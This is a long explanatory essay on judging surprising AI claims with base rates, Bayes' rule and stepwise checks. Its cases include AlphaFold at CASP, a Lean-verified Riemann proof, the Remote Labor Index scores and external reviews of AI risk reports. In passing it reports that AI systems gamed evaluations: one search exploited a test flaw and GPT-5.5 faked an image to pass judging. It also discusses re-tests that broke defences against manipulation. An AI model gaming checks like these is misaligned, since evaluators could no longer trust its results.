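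Bayes' rule shows why the second criticism matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating reduces the reader's estimate only from 10% to 8.6%.

METR had made similar points before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from earlier Claude models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that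 the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Few comparable cases, and data that stay inside

Outsiders have re-tested few claims about safety training, so the reference class for such a claim is small. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that others could verify or refute. The broadest comparison is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI).

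Published defences against misuse and manipulation have a longer, poor record. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences in 2020, and none held up as claimed. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 newer ones in 2025, and most failed in over 90% of attempts. Neither group was a random sample. Defences also have to withstand people who are trying to break them, whereas o3's test scenarios were fixed in advance. The record is a good reason to ask for a stronger re-test of a safety claim, but not to assume that the o3 result would fail one.

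Outsiders often cannot run such a re-test because the developer holds the data. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the models' internal reasoning, and only for the length of the project. Without that access, other researchers cannot repeat the experiment in which the team edited o3's chain of thought.

Anthropic has let METR see much more than the public, but METR could not publish all of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since helping rivals speed up their research could itself increase the risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But METR noted that much of the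 removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who have not seen it cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review of misalignment or removed passages from it, but did neither. The review was fairly light, and METR based it only on the internal version of the risk report. Even so, examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withheld material can therefore change the assessment, and readers of the public report cannot correct for it.

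Test scenarios are also hard to publish safely, because later models could learn them from the internet. A partial solution is to collect evidence from real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and inside the company, as well as fixed tests and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. But the developer controls these records too. Apollo Research has proposed that outside organisations routinely evaluate models during training, which would let someone other than the developer see whether a model became more honest or only better at recognising tests.

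## Surprising results that proved true

Most of the striking claims described so far proved exaggerated or false once outsiders could examine the data, code or model. A reader who judged only from those cases would doubt every outlier, including results that turned out to be some of the largest advances in AI.

### Protein structures that nobody had seen

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and for half a century researchers tried to predict the shape from the order of the units. Around 1990 some reported rapid progress. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that practical use did not confirm this progress, and that some teams may have "predicted" structures they already knew.

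In 1994 a group led by John Moult started CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures nobody has released, and teams usually have three weeks to predict them, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which team made each one.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of points along the chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. A score of about 20 is close to random, a score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and a prediction scoring above 95 is as accurate as a laboratory structure.

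From 2002 to 2016 the best scores barely moved, staying around 40 on the hardest proteins. In 2018 they rose to just over 60, and the first version of AlphaFold, from Google's sister company DeepMind, won the contest. In 2020, at the fourteenth contest (CASP14), AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest proteins, while the next-best predictions scored below 60. Its median over all proteins was 92.4, but that includes easier proteins, so comparing it with the earlier scores would exaggerate the jump. In the overall ranking, AlphaFold 2 had 244.0 points and the runner-up had 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*.

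Between 2002 and 2018, the best score on hard proteins rose by about 20 points over eight intervals between contests, or 2.5 points per interval. A reader who projected from that average would have expected about 63 in 2020, and a score above 80 would have looked like a mistake. A reader who projected from only the gain between 2016 and 2018 would have expected about 80. The surprise therefore depended largely on how much weight the reader gave to the years of stagnation.

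The assessors were suspicious too. In August 2020, when they knew the leading team only as group 427, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that either the team was close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues proposed testing the predictions on a receptor protein. They had held X-ray measurements of it for almost a decade but could not turn them into a structure without information that a sufficiently accurate prediction would supply. AlphaFold 2's prediction readily supplied it. The other teams' best models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be useful.

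Blind prediction settled the matter because it ruled out the rival explanations. Every team faced the same proteins, so DeepMind could not pick a favourable test. It was barely conceivable that unpublished structures of the other proteins had leaked, but the receptor's structure could not have leaked because nobody had it. Success on that protein was likely if the advance was real and almost impossible otherwise, so under Bayes' rule it was strong evidence that the advance was real.

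The result also lasted. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, accuracy on single proteins improved slightly by 2022 and hardly at all by 2024, apparently because predictions already matched the laboratory structures about as closely as measurement error allows. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, which *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* describes as a breakthrough.

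### Claude Mythos Preview and the browser test

The second case is more complicated because the critics were right about the test, but the claim still held up. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of attempts, compared with 1% for its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A rise of 71 percentage points between two models from one company is far outside the usual range, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result.

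Critics objected to the test conditions. Anthropic had used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's important defences. Nearly all of the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed and which might have appeared in the model's training data. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the full success rate dropped to 4.4%. Critics also pointed out that outsiders had found many of the same flaws with much smaller open models.

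These objections seriously weaken the 72% figure. Hundreds of successes that exploit the same two flaws are closer to two independent successes than to hundreds. But even without the two easiest flaws, the newer model's rate was 4.4%, more than four times the older model's rate with those flaws included. The fair conclusion in April was that there had been a leap, but its size was unknown.

The UK AI Security Institute supplied the missing evidence with tests that Anthropic had not designed. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small test network. That network was weakly defended, so a sceptic could repeat the complaint about missing defences. The institute's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, largely answers that complaint. Two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network,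 unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in.

The December conditions were still easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. The result also concerns a different company's models, so it does not confirm the 72%. But it makes it hard to argue that the spring's leap was mostly Anthropic's publicity, because a rival developer's models went further within eight months, and a government body did the measuring.

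### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's model. The base rate for such claims was zero, since mathematicians and amateurs had announced proofs for generations and none had survived scrutiny.

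Suppose that one claimed proof in 10,000 is correct. If a human referee accepts every correct proof and one wrong proof in 100, an accepted proof has only about a 1% chance of being correct. With a checker that accepts only one wrong proof in a million, that chance rises to 99%. These rates are invented, but they show why the kind of evidence mattered more than the record of past failures.

Alpöge's proof was of the second kind, with 17 million lines written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms (basic assumptions) or from earlier steps. The kernel checks a long or strange proof as strictly as a short one, and how convincing the argument sounds has no effect on the result.

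A computer check can still mislead if it checks the wrong thing. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean proofs, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all of them the day after the release:

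- **Is the statement right?** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
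- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last answer matters because, with Sakana's kernels, a long search found a flaw in the test instead of a faster program. An AI searching for a proof might likewise find a bug in the checker, but a proof that exploits a bug in one checker will probably fail in another that someone else wrote from scratch. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also showed, on the day of release, that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an assumption that made the result trivial.

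This proof belonged with computer-checked proofs of an agreed statement, which can be false only if the checking is at fault. The past failures were the wrong reference class because they were arguments in ordinary prose that human readers had to follow. People could accept this proof without understanding it. Two days after the release, KIberblick reported that nobody yet understood the argument.

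### Why reference classes for AI go stale

A base rate is useful only if the new case resembles the old ones. Surgical complication rates from five years ago are usually still useful, because patients and operations change slowly. But developers replace AI models every few months, so a base rate for AI can come entirely from systems that hardly anyone still uses.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, rose quickly. The benchmark's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* by Phan and colleagues (January 2025), reported a top score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, which accounts for some of the 66-point rise, but such a rise in 22 months would have seemed absurd to anyone who took 8% as a guide to what models could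 do.

A base rate drawn from a past trend can go out of date, just as one drawn from a past level can. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

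The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, 2026 was a year of catching up, and the rate should fall again. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact, and it fits the timing well.

METR has noted that two general indices of capability do not show the break visible in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149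 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, so a reader using loss alone would have expected o3 to be no more capable than GPT-4o.

The date of a break in a trend can also depend on which companies' models are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted results they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at the companies separately and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A trend for "the best model in the world" combines the two, so it could make a late improvement at one company look like a second acceleration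 of the whole field.

### Fifty findings re-tested on newer models

Published findings about language models also go out of date, and *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) measures how quickly. Queen and Zou took 50 widely cited findings and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the effect size by release date and used it to estimate the effect size at the end of September 2026. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has gone. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains.

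| Verdict | Findings | Share | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of long texts, inventing references, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Trouble with questions that need two facts, social biases, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a text |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and matters of judgement |
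| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring one's own answers when judging, praising what the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

One expired finding is from 2023, when 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models rarely invent references, though some still do. Another expired finding is that models prefer summaries written by AI; the fitted trend now shows the opposite preference. Most of the 50 findings had disappeared or clearly weakened within 15 months of publication.

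Published effects tend to be exaggerated, so some findings would shrink in a re-test even if models never changed. Queen and Zou's trends help separate exaggeration from the effect of changing models, because an exaggerated effect would be small even on older models, while one that is ageing shrinks from older models to newer ones. Their sample of 50 findings is small, however. If it were random, the 44% would have a standard error of 7 points, and highly cited findings may not be typical.

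Journals add delay. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old at publication. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 article reporting that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on written questions. All of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The measurement may be sound, but the phrase "generative AI" in the conclusion suggests that the result applies to the AI of 2026, which the data can't support.

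Only 11 of the 50 findings (22%) still held at roughly their original strength or greater. So if someone doubts a new claim because "language models can't do that", and their evidence is a well-known paper from 2023 or 2024, the paper more likely than not describes a weakness that has faded.

Some older evidence is still useful, though. A developer's report that its model judges its own answers impartially deserves as much doubt as ever, because models' bias toward their own answers has grown. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found no consistent improvement across successive models in judging how well documents answer a search query. On one set of queries, Google's Gemini Flash agreed with human judges most often at version 3.6 and less often at 3.7 and 3.8.

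Base rates for how researchers behave probably stay accurate longer than base rates for what models can do. Comparisons with untuned baselines inflated the reported gains of new optimizers in 2021 and again in 2025, even though models had changed greatly in between. Reporting the best of several runs exaggerates the score of any model. Readers can therefore keep discounting results for selection and weak comparisons while updating their view of what models can do.

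### One claim, three weightings

A simple way to correct for an outdated reference class is to give recent results more weight. For example, OpenAI might report a new model whose loss is 0.06 lower than that of its model from six months earlier. At the rates that Cotra and Denain fitted, loss fell by 0.011 per half-year before the break and by 0.078 after it. This example treats 2023 to 2025 as six half-years at the old rate and 2026 as two at the new one. The last row of the table gives each half-year half the weight of the one after it.

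| Reference class | Expected fall | Reported fall ÷ expected fall | Weight on half-years with a fall of at least 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 only | 0.011 | 5.5 | 0% |
| All eight half-years, equally weighted | 0.028 | 2.2 | 25% |
| All eight, recent ones weighted more | 0.061 | 1.0 | 75% |

The same claim looks extraordinary in the first row and ordinary in the third. If the last column is used as the base rate, and a report like this is nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the claim's probability rises from 25% to 75% with equal weights and from 75% to 96% with the heavier recent weights. With the oldest class, the probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, which is a good reason never to treat "it hasn't happened before" as a probability of zero.

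The heavier weighting leaves the equivalent of about three equally weighted half-years instead of eight, so one unusual period can dominate the estimate. If gw is right that 2026 was a year of catching up, the third row's forecast for 2027 is too high. When the conclusion depends this heavily on the weights, the base rate cannot settle the question, and the reader needs evidence about the particular model.

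### What a false alarm costs

How much doubt is reasonable also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the opening example, rejecting all 140 claims with striking scores means missing 45 true results, and believing them all means accepting 95 false ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, rejecting them all is better. If missing a true result is more than about 2.1 (95/45) times as bad as believing a false one, believing them all is better, even though most of the claims are false.

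For a single claim, acting as if it were true is worthwhile when its probability exceeds

cost of wrongly believing ÷ (cost of wrongly believing + cost of wrongly doubting)

A company's security team that read about Mythos Preview in spring 2026 might have thought the reported leap had a 30% chance of being real. If being unprepared for a real leap would cost 20 times as much as preparing for a false one, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a real leap is above 1/21, or about 5%. The team should therefore have started preparing at once, even while thinking the claim was probably exaggerated. Faster repair of known flaws would have been useful anyway, which lowers the net cost of preparing.

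A laboratory choosing an optimizer for an expensive training run might reach the opposite decision. If switching to a useless method would cost three times as much as missing a good one, switching is worthwhile only when the claim has more than a 75% chance of being true, so a 30% chance is not enough.

Dismissing a true claim and endorsing a false one often harm different people. A reviewer who dismisses a real advance rarely hears about it, because nobody follows up the rejected claim, but a reviewer who endorses a false one may have to retract in public. Doubt is therefore safer for the reviewer, even when others would lose more from a missed warning than from a false one. The CASP assessors avoided both mistakes with little effort. They neither accepted group 427's scores nor accused it of cheating, and they settled the matter with measurements that had been in their laboratory for almost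 ten years.

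## Checking a new claim step by step

Some of the checks in this reference take minutes with a calculator, while an independent re-test can take weeks, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones. A claim that Anthropic made in November 2026 shows how much a reader can learn from them.

The claim concerns the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) collected most of the projects from professionals who had already done the work for clients. Half of the projects had taken more than 11.5 hours. Three human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI's work passes if most of the judges think it is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

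In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

Estimating a probability requires a precise claim, which here is that human judges following the benchmark's usual rules would pass Fable 5.2 on at least 30% of the projects. The 30% threshold allows for some exaggeration but is still well above 21%. A reasonable starting range for the claim's probability is 60% to 85%. This range is a subjective judgement based on how well leading developers' scores held up in Epoch's comparison, lowered because freelance work is harder to grade than multiple-choice questions.

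### Step 1: the arithmetic

Passing 99 of 240 projects gives 41.25%, which rounds to 41.3%. The other three scores match 51, 50 and 43 passes. Only 24% of one-decimal scores are possible with 240 projects, so four unrelated numbers would all match a whole number of passes about once in 300 times. This suggests that each score comes from one full run with no projects left out.

Mazeika and colleagues had planned to score only the 230 private projects and publish the other ten. But no whole number of passes out of 230 rounds to 17.9% or 20.8%, so the scores apparently include the ten public projects. Even if Fable 5.2 passed all ten only because of leakage, it would have passed 89 of the 230 private projects, or 38.7%.

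An earlier model's score shows why missing projects matter. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported that US export controls had interrupted the test of Claude Fable 5 after 218 projects, with a score of 16.1%, or 35 passes. The full score could have ranged from 14.6%, if the model failed all 22 remaining projects, to 23.8%, if it passed them all. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240.

Scale Labs, one of the benchmark's makers, runs the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, which lists that score as 15.80, although 38/240 is 15.83%. A program that checked the leaderboard for impossible scores would wrongly flag this one because of the added zero.

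Fable 5.2 passes this step, but the range stays at 60% to 85%, because an inflated number of passes is also a whole number.

### Step 2: the ceiling

A second professional's work would not pass on every project either. If two equally skilled people did each project and the judges never called a tie, the second person's work would pass half the time. Ties count as passes, so if 40% of the comparisons were ties, it would pass 70% of the time. The 40% is a guess, since the benchmark's main measures don't include a pass rate for a second professional.

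So 41.3% is not suspiciously high. The model may also be closer to professional standard than it seems, because the natural comparison is with about 50% to 70%, not 100%. That range is not a strict limit, since an AI that was better than the professionals could exceed it.

### Step 3: noise

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so a reader has to calculate the standard error. For the difference between 41.3% and 21.3% on 240 projects each, it is

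√(0.4125 × 0.5875/240 + 0.2125 × 0.7875/240) = 4.1 percentage points

The 20-point gain is therefore nearly five standard errors. As with IQuest-Coder's two runs, a better test would count only the projects that one model passed and the other failed. Anthropic's page doesn't give that number, but a reader can work out the worst case. If the two models had no passes in common, they would differ on 150 projects, 99 passed only by Fable 5.2 and 51 only by Opus 5.5. An even split would give each model 75, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so 99 is still 3.9 standard deviations above that.

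Luck is also a poor explanation if the true rate is only 30%, since 99 passes would then be 3.8 standard deviations above the expected 72. If luck accounted for a fifth of the original doubt, removing it raises the range to 65% to 88%. The choice of a fifth is subjective, unlike the noise calculation.

### Step 4: earlier jumps

The obvious reference class is the benchmark's own history. The table shows how the best score rose; the last two rows come from Anthropic's page. The last column compares each row's odds of passing with those in the row above, which is fairer than comparing point gains when the early scores were close to zero.

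| Model with the best score | Passes out of 240 | Score | Gain (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% | 20.0 | 2.6 |

The new gain is the largest in points but not in odds. The July jump is an imperfect comparison, though, because the testers had also given the models better tools and more money.

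The new model's 23-point gain over Fable 5.1 on freelance projects doesn't stand out from other results on the same page. The model also gained 37 points on a robotics simulation, 29 on reading charts and 20 on business workflows. But Anthropic chose which results to present, so this evidence is mixed.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the Remote Labor Index result enough on its own to show that Fable 5.2 can do previously impossible tasks. He also notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on two tests in which a judge evaluates finished work. On one of them, AA-Briefcase, Opus 5.5 scored 1800 and Fable 5.2 scored 1785. Opus's lead on these tests is a reason for caution, because the Remote Labor Index works in a similar way.

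The freelance projects involve much more design and 3D work than office tasks, so a model with better vision could improve more on them. Fable 5.2 was rated 1,271 and Opus 5.5 was rated 1,202 in an outside test of building 3D scenes, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means Fable 5.2 would win about 60% of direct comparisons, which supports an improvement but hardly a doubling.

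A pessimist might multiply the odds by 0.7 for this step, and an optimist might leave them unchanged. The range becomes 57% to 88%. The weight given to each comparison is subjective.

### Step 5: selection and test conditions

Anthropic says its page shows each model at its highest available effort unless otherwise stated, but it labels this score "High effort", a setting below the maximum. The model might do better with more effort, or Anthropic may have tried several settings and reported the best. Picking the best of three equally good settings would add at most about 2.7 points, too little to explain the gain.

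Money and tools matter more. In 2025 the testers allowed each agent $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, the benchmark's other maker. Each model also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the money ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore reflects better tools and larger budgets as well as better models. Anthropic's page gives no budget for Fable 5.2.

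Whether the gain is real could depend on who or what judged the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On two newer models its scores were far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had faked one picture of a room with an image generator, and a judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. If a judge like this scored Fable 5.2 and inflated the result by the same factors of 2.3 to 2.9, the true score would be 14% to 18%, and the gain would disappear.

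Human judges are more likely, however. Most of the projects are private, so Anthropic would have needed the benchmark makers' help, and Scale Labs runs the human evaluations for developers who ask. Anthropic's product page doesn't name the judges but refers readers to the model's system card (its technical safety report) for the methods, so that is the next place to check.

Suppose the statement has an 85% to 95% chance of being true if Scale Labs' human judges did the scoring, and a 15% to 40% chance if an automated judge did. A pessimist who thinks human judging is 70% likely would use the lower figures and get 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 15%, or 64%. An optimist who thinks it is 90% likely would use the higher figures and get 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 90%. All six inputs are subjective, but the calculation shows that a sentence identifying the judges would be more useful than all the arithmetic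 so far.

Even human judging may have become less reliable. Mazeika and colleagues reported that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the AI work was failing at that point. Two judges who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

### Step 6: an independent re-test

No one seems to have published a re-run of the Remote Labor Index on Fable 5.2. A score on a second website may be a copy of the first score rather than a new measurement. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, for example, takes its results from the makers' leaderboards.

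The closest outside evidence comes from Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the scoring rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in the next round, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for employees.

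This is consistent with 41.3%, since a model with that score still fails most freelance projects. But it would be just as likely if the true score were 25%, so the range stays at 64% to 90%.

A re-run would be affordable for an institute but not for most readers. Running the model on 240 projects at $150 each would cost up to $36,000. In 2025 each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, so three judges per project would need about 137 hours in total.

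For many decisions, 64% to 90% is enough. Even at 64%, a company can reasonably try the model on a few of its own projects, because the trial is cheap and gives better evidence about its own work than any benchmark. But a company planning to stop hiring freelancers should wait for the re-test.

### A safety figure from the same launch

The same steps are much less useful for a figure about biological risk. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but without the strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on a trial in which participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and 14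 of 16 said so in a scenario about rare earths.

The arithmetic and ceiling checks add nothing here, because the counts are already given and any share up to 100% is possible. The noise is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 96% for 13 out of 16. The interval should be wider if members of the same team influenced one another.

Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The reference class has only this one earlier model, so it gives a weak base rate.

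Step 5 raises a more basic problem. The figure is based on what people believed would have happened without the model, not on how people without it actually did. It is also unclear what a high figure means for safety. The graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. Unless that number is known, a re-test could confirm the 13 out of 16 and still not settle whether the model is safe.

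A range of 40% to 90% seems fair for the probability that most such participants would really have failed without the model. This range is almost entirely subjective, and the six steps barely narrow it.

### When testers cannot test the model itself

Outsiders would also struggle to run the sixth step for the biology figure, because Anthropic decides who may use Mythos 5.2. The public version can be hard to test too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards flagged some of the testers' prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how most evaluators used the programming interface, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. They could then count the task as failed or retry it on an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

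Artificial Analysis recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Suppose a model solves 60% of the remaining 92%. Its overall score is 55.2% if every switched task counts as a failure, and 63.2% if Opus 4.8 solves them all. Neither figure measures what Fable 5 could do alone. The first is useful to a customer who would get refusals on those tasks, and the second to a customer who would use Opus 4.8 as a backup.

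Later models had the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first out of 74, but labels the result "Default Fallback". The fallback probably affects the Remote Labor Index very little, since designing a ring or a bathroom rarely involves biology or hacking, but it could greatly change a score in either of those fields.

These safeguards have a good purpose, and a developer would be wrong to remove them for everyone just to make benchmarking easier. Verified testers could get access to the unrestricted model under a confidentiality agreement, as some already do.

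### What a developer would need to disclose

Outsiders could check most of the 41.3% claim without seeing a single private project. They would need:

- **Results for each project.** A list of 240 code numbers with a pass or fail for each model would replace the worst-case calculation in step 3 with an exact one. Adding the three judges' votes would show how many passes were 2–1 decisions.
- **The number of runs.** If Anthropic ran the benchmark several times or at several effort settings, all the scores should be public, not only the best.
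- **Excluded items.** For each missing project, readers need the reason and whether it counted as a failure. They also need to know how many prompts went to another model.
- **Access to the model as tested.** This means the same version, effort setting, tools and budget. As with OpenAI's o3, a re-test of a different version can produce a much lower score without showing that the first one was wrong.

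The first three items take the developer almost no effort, because it already has the records. Providing access takes more effort and is sometimes risky, so an outside auditor is most useful there.

### Who checks at present

Several kinds of outside checking already exist, though in all of them the developer decides whether to take part. For a private benchmark such as the Remote Labor Index, the makers can run the test themselves, so the developer can't choose the judges. Commercial testers sometimes get a model before its launch, as Artificial Analysis did with Fable 5. Developers also invite specialists to examine particular dangers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with one of Anthropic's own risk assessments, and the system card for the 5.2 models has sections on tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

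Under a broader US scheme that is about to start, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The agreement is voluntary, and its effect on claims like this one will depend on what the auditors examine. Checking only whether a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures will not reveal who judged the 240 freelance projects. An auditor with access to the raw results could find that out in an afternoon, and could also verify figures too dangerous to publish in full.

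### How to word a flag

Until then, a reader who finds something odd can ask the developer. A useful flag gives the exact number and where it appeared, the calculation, the assumption behind the calculation and the information that would resolve the doubt. It also mentions at least one innocent explanation, since honest mistakes are common. For the Remote Labor Index, it could read:

> Your product page lists a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which fits 99 passes out of 240. Did human judges from Scale Labs score this run, and was it the only one? I mainly want to know whether people did the judging, because in July an automated judge overestimated other new models' scores by a factor of two to three.

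The six steps don't support an accusation like "Anthropic inflated its score." Calling the score "suspiciously high" is hardly better, because it hints at a motive without giving the developer anything to answer. A reader who publishes "64% to 90% likely" should also state what is likely, because otherwise people may take the remaining 10% to 36% as the chance of fraud, when it is mostly the chance that the judging was too generous.

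It is best to send the question to the developer first and allow a week or two for a reply, unless someone could be harmed in the meantime. If the answer resolves the doubt, the reader should say so as prominently as they raised it. If the developer doesn't reply, the reader can report that the question remains open. Silence is weak evidence of a problem, though, because companies ignore many questions about good results.
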